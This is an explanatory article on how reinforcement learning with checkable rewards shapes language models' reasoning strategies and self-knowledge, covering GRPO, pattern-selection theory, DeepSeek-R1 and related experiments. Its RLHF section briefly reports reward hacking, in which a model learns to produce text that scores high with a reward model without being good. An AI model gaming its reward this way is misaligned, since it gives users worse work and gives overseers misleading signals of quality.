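# How reinforcement learning shapes a language model's reasoning strategies and self-knowledge

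## How a language model is trained to reason

A large language model is a neural network that predicts text. In reinforcement learning (RL), a system makes many attempts at a task, each attempt gets a score, and training makes high-scoring attempts more likely to recur. Since 2024, AI developers have used RL to turn language models into reasoning models, which write out long reasoning before they answer and solve far more problems in mathematics and programming than earlier models did. In the purest form of the method, a program checks the final answer, and developers give the model no examples of good reasoning. Ways of reasoning that tend to end in a right answer become more common as training continues.

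This raises the question of which ways of reasoning such a reward favours, and whether the training creates them or only promotes ones the model already had. It also raises a question about self-knowledge, the accuracy of what a model states or signals about its own knowledge, abilities and reliability. A model that has become much better at algebra may not be able to predict which problems it will get wrong, or to describe how it now approaches them.

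### Tokens, probabilities and the policy

Language models process text as tokens, which can be words, pieces of words, punctuation marks, or short runs of digits. Given the tokens so far, the network computes the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. After "340 + 68 =", a model might assign 0.92 to "408", 0.04 to "398", and divide the remaining 0.04 among all the other tokens. To produce text, software draws one token at random according to these probabilities, appends it, and runs the network again on the longer text. This process is called sampling, and its randomness is why the same model can give different responses to the same question.

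The probability of a complete response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each taken given everything before it:

$$\pi_\theta(y \mid x) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1})$$

Here x is the prompt, y is the response, T is the number of tokens in the response, and θ is the model's weights, the billions of adjustable numbers in the network. π is the policy, the RL term for a rule that gives the probability of each possible action in each situation. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues, 2026) applies these terms to language models: the situation is the text so far, an action is the next token, and an action's only effect is to add that token to the text. Training of any kind changes θ and so shifts these probabilities. In these terms, a model has a way of reasoning to the extent that it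 gives a non-negligible probability to text that carries it out.

### Four stages and their signals

Training starts with pretraining, in which the model learns to predict the next token of existing text. Every position in every document supplies a right answer, so the training signal is dense. DeepSeek-V3-Base, from which the Chinese company DeepSeek built R1, was pretrained on 14.8 trillion tokens (Guo, Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025, *DeepSeek-R1*). A model at this stage is called a base model. It can plausibly continue almost any text, including a worked solution, but it has not yet been trained to be correct or useful. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022), the OpenAI paper that introduced InstructGPT, describes predicting the next token of a web page as a different objective from following a user's instructions.

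Their remedy began with supervised fine-tuning (SFT). Contractors wrote the responses they wanted to see for about 13,000 prompts, and the model learned to imitate them by predicting the next token, as in pretraining. Guo and colleagues argue that imitation can limit reasoning because solutions written by people often leave out reflection and checking, so a model trained to copy them learns to skip those steps too.

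The next stage was reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The contractors ranked several of the model's outputs for the same prompt. Ouyang and colleagues used rankings on 33,000 prompts to train a second network, called a reward model, to predict which output people would prefer. They then trained the language model on another 31,000 prompts, using the reward model's score as the reward. The training signal was now a single number for a whole response, which estimated how much people would like it. People preferred the outputs of a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT model trained this way to those of the original GPT-3, which is more than a hundred times larger. But reward models make mistakes, and under long training a language model can learn to produce text that scores high without being good. Researchers call this reward hacking, and DeepSeek gave it as a reason for not using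 reward models when training R1 on reasoning tasks.

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) replaces the learned reward model with a program that checks the model's answer, and the model gets a reward only if the answer passes. The name comes from *Tülu 3* (Lambert, Morrison and colleagues, 2024), which describes an openly documented set of models from the Allen Institute for AI. The largest model, with 405 billion parameters, scored 63.4% on the MATH benchmark of competition problems after SFT, 59.9% after a stage of training on preferences, and 67.3% after RLVR. In the RLVR stage, its score fell from 97.2% to 95.9% on HumanEval, a coding test, and did not change on a broad reasoning set. The gains were mostly in the kinds of task that the program checked.

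### One problem, one training step

Suppose the question is 17 × 24. The policy samples five complete responses, or rollouts. Each contains a chain of thought, which is the reasoning text a model writes before its answer, and the answer. A program extracts each answer and compares it with the stored value, 408.

| Rollout | Chain of thought, in brief | Answer | Reward |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 17 × 20 = 340 and 17 × 4 = 68, sum 408 | 408 | 1 |
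| 2 | no working | 398 | 0 |
| 3 | 340 + 68 = 398; redoes the addition and gets 408 | 408 | 1 |
| 4 | 24 × 10 = 240 and 24 × 7 = 158, sum 408 | 408 | 1 |
| 5 | 17 × 25 = 425, then subtracts 25 instead of 17 | 400 | 0 |

The algorithm compares each reward with the group's average, here 0.6, and adjusts the weights to make the rollouts above the average slightly more probable and those below it slightly less. If all five answers had been right, or all five wrong, every reward would have equaled the average and the model would have learned nothing from that question. DeepSeek's version of this comparison is called Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). The step then repeats with new questions and the updated model.

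Real training runs differ mainly in scale. DeepSeek trained R1-Zero, the version of R1 that used RL alone, for 10,400 steps. Each step used 32 questions with 16 rollouts per question, for a total of about 5.3 million rollouts. The maximum rollout length was 32,768 tokens at first and 65,536 later. The supplement to the *Nature* version of the paper, *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (2025), describes the training system as a loop of separate modules: one samples the responses, one runs the reference and reward models, one applies the rule-based checks (matching an answer, executing code), and one updates the weights.

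Rollout 4 contains two mistakes, 24 × 7 = 158 and 240 + 158 = 408, which cancel out. It gets the same reward as the clean solution in rollout 1, so the update makes all its lines a little more probable, including the mistaken ones. Rollout 5 uses a good method but makes one slip, and the update makes all of it less probable. The reward depends on the answer alone, so training changes the reasoning text only through its association with right answers. That association is noisy for a single question, but the noise tends to average out over millions of rollouts. Bad multiplication rarely leads to the right answer, while redoing a doubtful sum, as in rollout 3, often does.

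Reasoning strategies, which are recurring ways of approaching a problem that an observer can recognise in the chain of thought, spread in this way. Examples include splitting 24 into 20 and 4, rounding to an easy number and correcting afterwards, and checking a result before committing to it. Nobody has to name these strategies or write them into the reward.

DeepSeek rewarded its models for more than correct answers. R1-Zero also received a format reward for placing its reasoning between designated markers, which didn't constrain what the reasoning said. Its developers disliked the way it mixed English and Chinese while reasoning, so for the final R1 they added a reward equal to the share of words in the chain of thought that belonged to the target language. In R1's last stage, a safety reward covered the whole response, including the reasoning. Both of these added rewards act directly on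 the reasoning text, and the language reward slightly reduced performance. R1-Zero is therefore better evidence of what answer-checking does by itself.

### o1 and DeepSeek-R1

By 2022, researchers had found that language models scored higher on hard problems when prompted to write out their working, either with worked examples or just with the words "Let's think step by step". OpenAI's o1, announced in September 2024, was the first prominent model whose developer reported training the chain of thought itself with large-scale RL. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) reported that o1 solved an average of 74% of the problems on the 2024 AIME, a fifteen-question American mathematics competition for strong high-school students, with a single attempt at each. GPT-4o, the company's earlier general model, solved 12%. o1's accuracy rose steadily both with more RL and with more time to think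 on each problem. OpenAI wrote that o1 had learned to recognise and correct its mistakes, break hard steps into simpler ones, and change approach when one was failing.

Outsiders could not check much of this because OpenAI did not publish the method in any detail and withheld the raw chains of thought from users, apart from a few examples in the announcement. *When a language model is optimized for reasoning* (2024), an early independent analysis, used the length of each hidden chain, which OpenAI disclosed, because the contents were not available.

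DeepSeek-R1 changed that in January 2025, when DeepSeek released the models and described how it had trained them. The company trained R1-Zero with RL directly from the base model, without SFT. During training, the model's accuracy on the same AIME problems rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, its responses grew much longer, and it checked its own work more often. This is the strongest early evidence that rewarding right answers is enough to produce a reasoning model, given a capable base model. That condition matters because, by DeepSeek's own account, the pretraining data included a good deal of mathematical reasoning, as well as web pages containing answers written by OpenAI's models.

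R1 itself had a longer training process with four stages, and its AIME scores show what each stage contributed. Training on a few thousand example conversations brought the base model to 59.0%, and RL with rule-based rewards raised that to 74.0%. A second, larger round of SFT, which mixed reasoning with general tasks, brought the score to 78.1%. A final round of RL, with preference rewards in its last 400 steps, brought it to 79.8%. That final round barely improved the mathematics score, but it raised the score on ArenaHard, a test of which responses a judge prefers, from 75.6 to 92.3.

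OpenAI has since marked o1 as deprecated, and RL has become routine. Clay and colleagues describe it in 2026 as a dominant framework for training after pretraining, used for following human intent and for safety as well as for reasoning. R1's last stage already combined these purposes in one run. DeepSeek named tool use and software engineering as the next areas for RL, since running code can check an answer much as an answer key does. Developers of the leading closed models of late 2026 still do not publish complete recipes, so most research on the mechanism uses open models such as Alibaba's Qwen and the Allen Institute's OLMo. We can only infer that its findings apply to the largest systems.

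### Solving a problem once and solving it reliably

A model's responses vary from sample to sample, so a single accuracy figure doesn't show how many problems it could solve given more attempts. Researchers therefore report pass@k, the share of problems the model solves at least once in k sampled attempts. Pass@1 is ordinary accuracy, and pass@k for large k is closer to a measure of how many problems the model can solve at all.

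The standard way to estimate it comes from *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021), the paper on OpenAI's Codex. Draw n samples for a problem, with n at least k, count the c correct ones, and compute the chance that a random choice of k among them includes a correct one:

$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - \frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}$$

The score is the average of this value over all problems. If 4 of 16 samples are right, pass@1 is 0.25 and pass@8 is about 0.96. Putting the observed rate of 0.25 into the simpler formula 1 − (1 − p)^k gives 0.90 for pass@8, and the Codex paper showed that this formula gives estimates that are too low on average.

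Someone who asks the model a question once gets the 0.25 success rate rather than the 0.96, because getting one good answer from eight attempts requires a way to pick the right one. A majority vote is a partial substitute. Taking the most common of 16 answers raised R1-Zero's AIME score from 77.9% to 86.7%. RLVR can raise pass@1 by making the policy produce correct answers more often on problems it could already sometimes solve. Whether it also lets the model solve new problems is disputed.

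### Accuracy and self-knowledge

Two models can have the same accuracy but differ in self-knowledge. For example, both might solve 60 problems out of 100, but one attaches 95% confidence to every answer, while the other attaches 95% to most of its correct answers and 20% to most of its wrong ones. Only the second model's confidence helps a user decide which answers to check. A third model that solves 5 problems in 100, and puts its chances at 5%, has a more accurate view of its abilities than the model that solves 60 and claims 95%. An answer key is enough to test accuracy, but testing self-knowledge also requires comparing what the model indicated about each answer with how that answer turned out. Calibration is one form of agreement between the two.

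The reward in RLVR involves no such comparison. If rollout 1 had ended with "certainly 408" and rollout 4 with "408, but this is a guess", the program would have extracted 408 from both and given each a reward of 1. An answer of 398 earns 0 however confidently it is stated. This training may still change what a model says about its own reliability, since every update changes weights that the model also uses when it talks about itself, but the reward does not steer that change towards accuracy.

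## How a reward makes a strategy more likely

In the 17 × 24 example, one training step made three rollouts slightly more probable and two slightly less. The rule behind that step is short, and we can use it to work out which features of the reasoning will spread and roughly how fast.

### The policy gradient

RL aims to raise the expected reward. When the reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the expected reward is just the probability that a sampled response is correct:

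$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x)}[R(y)] = \sum_y \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\, R(y)$$

To raise J in small steps, the training software needs its gradient, the direction in which to move the weights so that J rises fastest. The checking program can't supply this, because it only returns a number and contains none of the model's weights. The weights affect J only by changing how probable each response is. The derivative of a probability equals the probability times the derivative of its logarithm, so the gradient is again an average over sampled responses:

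$$\nabla_\theta J = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x)}\big[(R(y) - b)\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\big]$$

The last factor is the change in the weights that most increases the log-probability of response y. The algorithm therefore samples some responses, finds the change that would make each one more likely, multiplies each change by its response's reward minus b, and averages the results. Researchers call this average the policy gradient.

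The number b is a baseline, and it can take any value that doesn't depend on the response. Changing b adds an equal push to every sampled response, which cancels out on average because the probabilities of all possible responses add up to 1. But b does affect the noise. With b = 0, right answers get a push up and wrong answers get none, so wrong answers become rarer only because right ones become more likely. With b near the model's average success rate, wrong answers also get a direct push down, and an estimate from a handful of samples is usually less erratic.

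The log-probability of a response is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens, so every token in a rollout gets the same multiplier.

### Comparing rollouts for one question

Older algorithms such as PPO (Proximal Policy Optimization) train a second network, called a critic, to estimate the baseline. GRPO drops the critic and uses the other rollouts for the same question. According to *OR Else* (2026), a paper on policy optimization, the method first appeared in DeepSeekMath, a DeepSeek project that preceded R1. For a group of G rollouts with rewards R₁ to R_G, the multiplier for rollout i, called its advantage, is

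$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \mu}{\sigma}$$

where μ is the group's mean reward and σ its standard deviation. In the 17 × 24 example, where the mean reward was 0.6, the standard deviation is about 0.49, so each correct rollout gets an advantage of about +0.82 and each wrong one about −1.22. The advantages add up to zero.

Full implementations use two methods to limit how much training changes the model. Clipping stops a token from contributing once an update has changed its probability by more than a set proportion, often 20%, in the direction of its advantage. A further term penalizes the model for moving away from the starting model, which matters for the theory below.

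When the answers in a group are all right or all wrong, every advantage is zero, so the model learns nothing from that group. (Software adds a tiny constant to σ to avoid dividing zero by zero.) This is due as much to the limited information in the sample as to the formula. If all eight answers are wrong, there is nothing to imitate, and the check can't identify which came closest. It also can't identify which habits mattered when all eight are right.

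Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, worked out how often this happens. If the model solves a question with probability p, the chance of a unanimous group is

$$p^G + (1-p)^G$$

The chance that a group of eight rollouts is unanimous, meaning all correct or all wrong, is under 1% for a question the model solves half the time, but 66% for one it solves 5% of the time. Bay and Yearick estimate that 44% of groups of eight would be unanimous on Big-Math, a set of 215,608 problems with measured solve rates. The DAPO algorithm discards unanimous groups and samples replacements.

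They also showed that, for right-or-wrong rewards and leaving the brakes aside, one question's GRPO update has a simple exact form:

$$g = \sigma\,(\bar{s}_+ - \bar{s}_-), \qquad \sigma = \frac{\sqrt{k(G-k)}}{G}$$

Here k is the number of correct rollouts, and the two s terms are the average directions that make the correct rollouts and the wrong rollouts more likely. The update moves the model towards the average success and away from the average failure, in proportion to σ, which is largest when half the rollouts are correct. With eight rollouts, σ is 0.50 if four are correct and 0.33 if one is. Dr. GRPO, a variant that doesn't divide by σ, makes updates in proportion to σ², which is 0.25 and 0.11 for the same two groups. Dividing by σ therefore gives relatively more weight to questions that the model almost always or almost never solves. Bay and Yearick calculate that on Big-Math it raises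 these questions' share of the training signal from 13.9% to 24.7%.

Questions that the model rarely answers correctly also need larger groups of rollouts. At a 50% success rate, 11 rollouts give 95% of the average update that a very large group would give, but at a 5% success rate, it takes 69 rollouts to reach that level. A strategy that helps only on hard problems is therefore reinforced less regularly than one that helps on problems of medium difficulty.

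### What happens to one feature of the reasoning

The update acts on whole rollouts, but we can work out its effect on a strategy by treating the strategy as a feature that a rollout either has or lacks, such as checking the sum before answering. Suppose n of the G rollouts are correct, and the feature occurs in k⁺ of the correct ones and k⁻ of the wrong ones. The net push on the feature is the sum of the advantages of the rollouts that contain it. Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026), in *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*, derived this push to explain results from a small model trained to rewrite strings of symbols, but the algebra applies to any right-or-wrong reward.

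The mean reward is n/G and the standard deviation is √(n(G−n))/G. Substituting these into the formula for the advantage gives one value for every correct rollout and another for every wrong one:

$$A^+ = \sqrt{\frac{G-n}{n}}, \qquad A^- = -\sqrt{\frac{n}{G-n}}$$

Adding up k⁺ copies of the positive value and k⁻ copies of the negative one gives

$$A^+k^+ + A^-k^- = \sqrt{n(G-n)}\left(\frac{k^+}{n} - \frac{k^-}{G-n}\right)$$

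The square root is positive and the same for every feature in the group. Features differ only in the bracketed term, which is a feature's share among the successes minus its share among the failures.

Take eight rollouts, four of them correct. The advantages are then exactly +1 and −1.

| Feature | Share of correct rollouts | Share of wrong rollouts | Difference | Net push |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
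| Checks the result | 3 of 4 | 1 of 4 | 0.75 − 0.25 = 0.5 | +2 |
| Opens with "Okay" | 2 of 4 | 2 of 4 | 0.5 − 0.5 = 0 | 0 |
| Guesses without working | 0 of 4 | 2 of 4 | 0 − 0.5 = −0.5 | −2 |

Training makes checking more likely and guessing less likely. It doesn't change the likelihood of the harmless habit, although that habit appears in half of the rewarded texts.

If each rollout opens with "Okay" half the time regardless of whether it succeeds, the two counts tie in this way in only 27% of such groups. In the rest, chance makes the habit more or less likely, and over many questions these changes tend to cancel out.

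Because all the rollouts in a group answer the same question, the comparison also removes much of the effect of difficulty. Suppose a model checks its work mostly on hard questions. Checking might then correlate with failure across the whole training set, but GRPO only compares how well rollouts with and without checking do on the same question.

The average version of the formula is a covariance. For a feature F and a reward R that are each 0 or 1,

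$$\mathrm{Cov}(F, R) = P(R{=}1)\,P(R{=}0)\,\big(\mathbb{E}[F \mid R{=}1] - \mathbb{E}[F \mid R{=}0]\big)$$

The reward reinforces whatever is associated with success, even if it doesn't contribute to it. If a model usually writes "Wait" just before it checks a result, "Wait" will become more common along with the checking, even if the word itself doesn't help.

Rejection fine-tuning is a simpler method that keeps only the correct rollouts and trains the model to imitate them, so how often a step appears in failures has no effect. Suppose a faulty step appears in two of the four successes and in all four failures. GRPO makes the step less likely, with a net push of −2, but under rejection fine-tuning the step is in half of the examples and the model learns to copy it along with everything else. Abdulsalam and colleagues note that with unlimited samples and very small updates, imitating a model's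 own successes moves the weights in the same direction as the policy gradient, and that the difference comes from training repeatedly on small batches of accepted rollouts. Their derivation also leaves out clipping, the penalty for leaving the starting model and differences between tokens, so it gives the direction of the pressure on a feature but not the feature's exact later frequency.

### Choosing a pattern, then answering

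The feature formula covers one update. To find out where many updates lead, Chen, Li and Zou (2025), in *On the Mechanism of Reasoning Pattern Selection in Reinforcement Learning*, reduced reasoning to two steps. Given a question q, the model picks a reasoning pattern r with probability π(r | q), and then it answers. Each pattern has a success rate p_succ(r), the probability of a right answer once the model has picked it. Overall accuracy is the average of the success rates, weighted by how often the model picks each pattern:

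$$\mathrm{Acc} = \sum_r \pi(r \mid q)\, p_{\text{succ}}(r)$$

They then assumed that training changes the choice of pattern and leaves the success rates alone. Everything in their theory rests on this.

Most RL runs subtract a penalty from the reward for moving away from a reference model, normally the model at the start of training. Clay and colleagues explain it as a guard against reward hacking and against losing fluent language. The penalty is a coefficient β times the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one set of probabilities lies from another. With fixed success rates, the quantity to maximise is

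$$\sum_r \pi(r \mid q)\left[p_{\text{succ}}(r) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(r \mid q)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(r \mid q)}\right]$$

This has an exact solution. Define a new distribution π* by multiplying each starting share by exp(p_succ(r)/β) and rescaling so that the results add up to 1. The expression above then equals a constant minus β times the divergence between π and π*. A divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when the two distributions match, so the best policy is π* itself:

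$$\pi^*(r \mid q) = \frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(r \mid q)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{p_{\text{succ}}(r)}{\beta}\right)$$

where Z does the rescaling.

Suppose a model uses a good pattern 10% of the time, with a success rate of 0.8, and a mediocre one 90% of the time, with a success rate of 0.5. Its accuracy is 0.53. With β = 0.1, the good pattern gets a weight of 0.1 × e⁸ and the mediocre one 0.9 × e⁵. The ratio between them is (0.1/0.9) × e³, or about 2.23, so the good pattern's share rises to about 0.69. The result depends heavily on β:

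| β | Final share of the good pattern | Final accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.13 | 0.54 |
| 0.1 | 0.69 | 0.71 |
| 0.05 | 0.98 | 0.79 |
| 0.01 | more than 0.999 | 0.80 |

Chen and colleagues give 0.001 as a typical value in practice. At that setting, even a small advantage in success rate eventually lets one pattern displace the rest, with some loss of variety.

The formula multiplies a pattern's starting share, so a pattern that starts at exactly zero stays there, however good it would be. A pattern that starts at one in a million can in principle become common, but training may take unreasonably long to make it so.

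### When the best pattern is rare

To study speed, Chen and colleagues set β to zero and replaced the neural network with a table that holds one adjustable score for each pattern. The model picks patterns with probabilities that depend on these scores, and a higher score means a larger share. Under the policy gradient with very small steps, the score θ_r of pattern r changes at the rate

$$\frac{d\theta_r}{dt} = \pi(r \mid q)\,\big(p_{\text{succ}}(r) - \mathrm{Acc}\big)$$

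This is the covariance from before, with "uses pattern r" as the feature. A pattern's score rises if the pattern succeeds more often than the model does on average, and it rises in proportion to how often the model already uses the pattern. A rare pattern gains slowly even if it is excellent, because it seldom appears in the samples.

Chen and colleagues distinguish a fast regime from a slow one. Training is in the fast regime if the model's overall accuracy already exceeds the success rate of every pattern except the best. Suppose pattern A succeeds 90% of the time, B 60% and C 20%, and the model starts out using them 60%, 30% and 10% of the time. Its overall accuracy is then 74%. Only A's success rate is higher than that, so A's score rises while B's and C's fall.

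Their example of the slow regime has starting shares of 0.05 for the best pattern (A), 0.70 for the next best (B) and 0.25 for the rest (C). With the same illustrative success rates as before, accuracy is now 0.515, so A and B, which succeeds at a rate of 0.6, are both above average. A's score rises at a rate of 0.05 × 0.385, about 0.019, and B's at 0.70 × 0.085, about 0.060. B's margin over the average is less than a quarter of A's, but B's score rises faster because B appears fourteen times as often. A's share falls slightly at first, although A is the best pattern and its score is rising.

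The turn comes when accuracy passes 0.6. From then on B is below average too, and its score starts to fall. For these numbers that happens when C's share drops below three quarters of A's. Solving the equations numerically gives roughly this course, with time in arbitrary units:

| Time | Share of A (0.9) | Share of B (0.6) | Share of C (0.2) | Accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0.05 | 0.70 | 0.25 | 0.52 |
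| 12 | 0.05 | 0.85 | 0.10 | 0.57 |
| 40 | 0.06 | 0.89 | 0.05 | 0.60 |
| 68 | 0.15 | 0.81 | 0.04 | 0.63 |
| 85 | 0.49 | 0.47 | 0.04 | 0.73 |

At time 40 in this run, accuracy is levelling off at 0.60 and the model uses B almost exclusively, but its best pattern is still rare. Someone who stopped the run there might reasonably conclude that RL had found the model's best method. Chen and colleagues prove that accuracy never falls during the process in this setting, so a flat stretch in the curve doesn't distinguish a finished run from one like this.

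The paper proves an upper limit on how long the slow stage can last, but it doesn't show that the stage ever lasts nearly that long. The limit grows faster than exponentially as the best pattern gets rarer. In the example above, the limit is more than 10⁴³ time units, while the stage actually ends at about 40. The theorem therefore doesn't support the paper's description of the wait as potentially prohibitive.

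Training can be slow even in the "fast" regime. With starting shares of 0.05, 0.92 and 0.03, accuracy is 0.603, just above B's success rate, so the condition for the fast regime holds even though the model uses A only 5% of the time. The speed guaranteed by the proof has the square of A's starting share as a factor, so it is 144 times lower here than with a starting share of 0.60. In both regimes, much of the delay comes from the best pattern being rare at the start.

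### Why supervised fine-tuning first helps

If RL is slow because the best pattern is rare, SFT can directly make that pattern more common. In the same simplified model, Chen and colleagues show that SFT moves the patterns' shares towards their shares in the example data, whatever their success rates. Suppose the examples use A, B and C in proportions of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1. SFT alone brings accuracy to 0.71 and no further, because the model also learns the worse patterns in the examples. RL can then raise accuracy towards A's 0.9 without the slow stage. This is one reason SFT commonly comes before RL, since SFT makes good patterns frequent and RL then shifts the model towards the best of them.

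Clay and colleagues tested how much a behaviour's starting probability matters by using fine-tuning to change it before RL. They rewarded a model only for exactly reproducing an arbitrary line from a film. Copies fine-tuned on data in which the line made up 20% of the examples learned it quickly under RL, while copies fine-tuned to suppress the line never learned it. Among unmodified models, Qwen2-7B produced the line about 3.5% of the time and learned it after about 40 steps without progress, while Qwen3-1.7B, at about 0.5%, failed. The comparison between the fine-tuned copies is better evidence, because the two unmodified models also differ in size and generation. The same paper reports similar behaviour on a problem from the 2025 AIME, which is relevant because a film line isn't a reasoning pattern.

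The equations of Chen and colleagues use exact averages, so every pattern with a nonzero share has some influence. A real run uses only the rollouts it samples, and a response that doesn't appear in a group can't be rewarded there. Training can therefore miss a rare pattern entirely, rather than just reinforce it slowly. In a group of 16, a response with a probability of 3.5% appears at least once 43% of the time, while one with a probability of 0.5% appears only 8% of the time.

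### What the experiments measured

Chen and colleagues based their assumption of fixed success rates on experiments with real language models. They compared models before and after RLVR on three kinds of task, using PPO rather than GRPO for the models they trained themselves. In the countdown task, the model adds and subtracts given numbers to reach a target, for example making 9 from 1, 2, 3 and 7. In long arithmetic, it evaluates a long expression with nested parentheses. The maths tasks were variants of difficult problems from the MATH benchmark, such as counting the possible whole-number lengths for the third side of a triangle. The researchers used a model with half a billion parameters for the first two tasks. For the maths tasks, they compared Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with a publicly available version that other researchers had trained with RLVR.

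For countdown and maths, the researchers had another language model, DeepSeek-V3, group a sample of responses by pattern and then sort the remaining responses into those groups. One countdown pattern was to start with the largest numbers and adjust with smaller ones. Another was to look for a pair that reaches the target directly. For long arithmetic, the researchers counted the lines of working.

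RL greatly changed how often the model used each pattern. On countdown, the model mainly used three patterns before RL, and after 5,000 steps it mostly used the one with the highest success rate. On long arithmetic, it converged on the most accurate pattern, which was to write one or two lines of working. In number theory, the less accurate patterns became rarer, and in geometry, only the most accurate one became more common.

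To measure success rates within a pattern, Chen and colleagues took the beginning of a response that the model had written before RL and had the models from before and after RL complete it. The two models' success rates were often about the same, most clearly on countdown. The paper says the rates "sometimes" stay stable, and a later conference version, *Reshaping Reasoning in LLMs*, calls them "relatively stable". A comparison of two 32-billion-parameter models gave a similar result for how often each pattern was used, but it used only one question per task and couldn't measure success within a pattern.

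There are two reasons to be cautious about this stability. First, the test measures how well the trained model finishes an opening written by its predecessor, so it could miss a gain if RL taught the model to carry out the same pattern better from the first line. Second, a language model sorted the reasoning into patterns, and Chen and colleagues acknowledge that this sorting needs further validation. The sorting affects the result because if a single pattern called "checks the answer" covers both careful and careless checks, a shift towards careful ones will look like a rising success rate within that pattern. If careful and careless checks are separate patterns, the same shift will look like selection between them. Counting lines avoids the language model's judgement, but the number of lines is a crude measure of how a model reasons.

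### Whether success rates within a pattern stay fixed

The policy gradient does not hold success rates constant. Correct multiplication is more common in successful rollouts than in failed ones, so by the formula above, the update makes it more likely too. Chen and colleagues justify their assumption that success rates stay constant by suggesting that a network can change which pattern it picks much more easily than how well it carries the pattern out. Only an experiment can settle whether this is true of real networks.

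In *Select and Improve*, Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman (2026) ran an experiment in which they knew the strategies in advance. They used arithmetic on eleven abstract symbols and reassigned the symbols to numbers in every problem, so that a pretrained model's ordinary arithmetic habits wouldn't be enough. In evaluation problems, the model gets a starting value and must find the result of several operations. In inversion problems, it gets the result and must find the starting value. The model can reason forward through the operations, which suits evaluation, or backward by undoing them, which suits inversion.

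Researchers fine-tuned Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on forward solutions only, backward solutions only, or a random mixture of the two, using problems of two to five steps. All three versions reached about 80% accuracy. The forward-only model solved nearly all evaluation problems and 60–65% of inversion problems, and the backward-only model showed roughly the reverse. The mixed model chose a direction at random, so it chose the unsuitable one about half the time. The researchers then trained all three models with GRPO on harder problems of six to nine steps. The forward-only model levelled off at about 60% and the backward-only model at about 50%, while the mixed model passed 95% on both types of problem in all three runs.

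Selection explains most of that difference. Forward and backward reasoning look so different on the page that a simple rule-based classifier can tell them apart. It showed that the mixed model learned to reason forward on evaluation problems and backward on inversion problems. The theory allows for this because π(r | q) depends on the question, but examples with a single question don't show it.

Success rates also rose during RL. In the mixed model, the share of attempts that used the suitable direction but still got the wrong answer fell. The backward-only model gives clearer evidence, because its accuracy on inversion problems rose substantially even though it had only one strategy and so nothing to select. Krishnamurthy and colleagues found that this kind of improvement depended on the RL problems being harder than the SFT problems. When the two sets were similarly difficult, RL did not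 improve performance on harder problems.

The assumption of fixed success rates is false in general, but it is a fair approximation when the model already carries out its patterns about as well as the training problems require. The evidence that selection matters more than execution comes from a small model on an artificial task. The researchers had supplied two good strategies and left the choice between them nearly random, so the model had unusually much to gain from choosing better. A model that already chose well would have to get more of its gains from better execution.

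Krishnamurthy and colleagues also raised the proportion of evaluation problems in the RL data from 50% to 75% and 90%. The mixed model reached near-perfect accuracy every time, and the share of forward reasoning in its rollouts settled close to the share of evaluation problems. Forward reasoning was more common in the 90% run because the training set contained more problems that suited it, not because it had become a better strategy.

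## Which reasoning habits grow, and where they come from

In the symbol-arithmetic experiment, researchers gave the model two strategies before RL began, so they knew where its habits came from. R1-Zero started RL as a plain base model, so any habit that grew in it either already appeared in its output before RL or arose during RL.

### Longer responses and second thoughts

DeepSeek's prompt told R1-Zero only to reason first and then answer, so that the company could see which habits developed without being requested. *DeepSeek-R1* reports that the model's responses grew longer, and that it checked its work more often and increasingly tried alternative approaches within a single response. In one response from partway through training, the model stopped in the middle of solving √(a − √(a + x)) = x, wrote that it had reached an "aha moment" and started again from the original equation. The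 word "wait" also suddenly became more common in such passages, though this doesn't show that the word caused the higher scores.

Part of the growth in response length depended on the maximum rollout length, which DeepSeek doubled at step 8,200. Both response length and accuracy then jumped. A rollout that hits the limit before stating an answer can't pass the check, so the old limit had probably been cutting off long reasoning that would have succeeded.

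The algorithm can also lengthen responses without improving them. A common version of GRPO, which *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) uses, divides each rollout's contribution by its number of tokens. If two wrong rollouts both have an advantage of −1, each token in a 1,000-token rollout contributes −0.001, while each token in a 4,000-token rollout contributes only −0.00025. This weaker penalty per token favors long wrong answers over short ones. The formula that DeepSeek published for R1 doesn't include this division, but it may affect replications that do.

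RL does not always make responses longer. *R1-Zero's "Aha Moment" in Visual Reasoning on a 2B Non-SFT Model* (2025) compares several attempts to repeat DeepSeek's result with models that also process images. In two of them, responses got shorter and no "aha moment" appeared.

### Four habits in the Countdown game

Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners*, asked why the same RL training helps some models much more than others. They used Countdown with all four arithmetic operations. Given 25, 30, 3 and 4 and a target of 32, for example, a player can write (30 − 25 + 3) × 4. The researchers tracked four habits, which might look like this on that puzzle:

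- **Verification:** checking a result, as in "30 + 4 is 34, which is too high".
- **Backtracking:** giving up a failing approach, as in "adding won't work, so try multiplying".
- **Subgoal setting:** choosing an intermediate step, as in "first make 8".
- **Backward chaining:** reasoning from the target, as in "32 is 4 × 8, so the other numbers must make 8".

Two base models of similar size, Alibaba's Qwen-2.5-3B and Meta's Llama-3.2-3B, responded differently to 250 steps of training with PPO. Both started with low scores. Around step 30, Qwen's responses became much longer and more accurate, and it finished at about 60%, compared with 30% for Llama. Verification and backtracking increased in Qwen as its score rose, while Llama showed little of either. Later in training, Qwen often stopped writing out its checks and just tried combinations until one worked, so a count of explicit checks would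 miss some of its searching.

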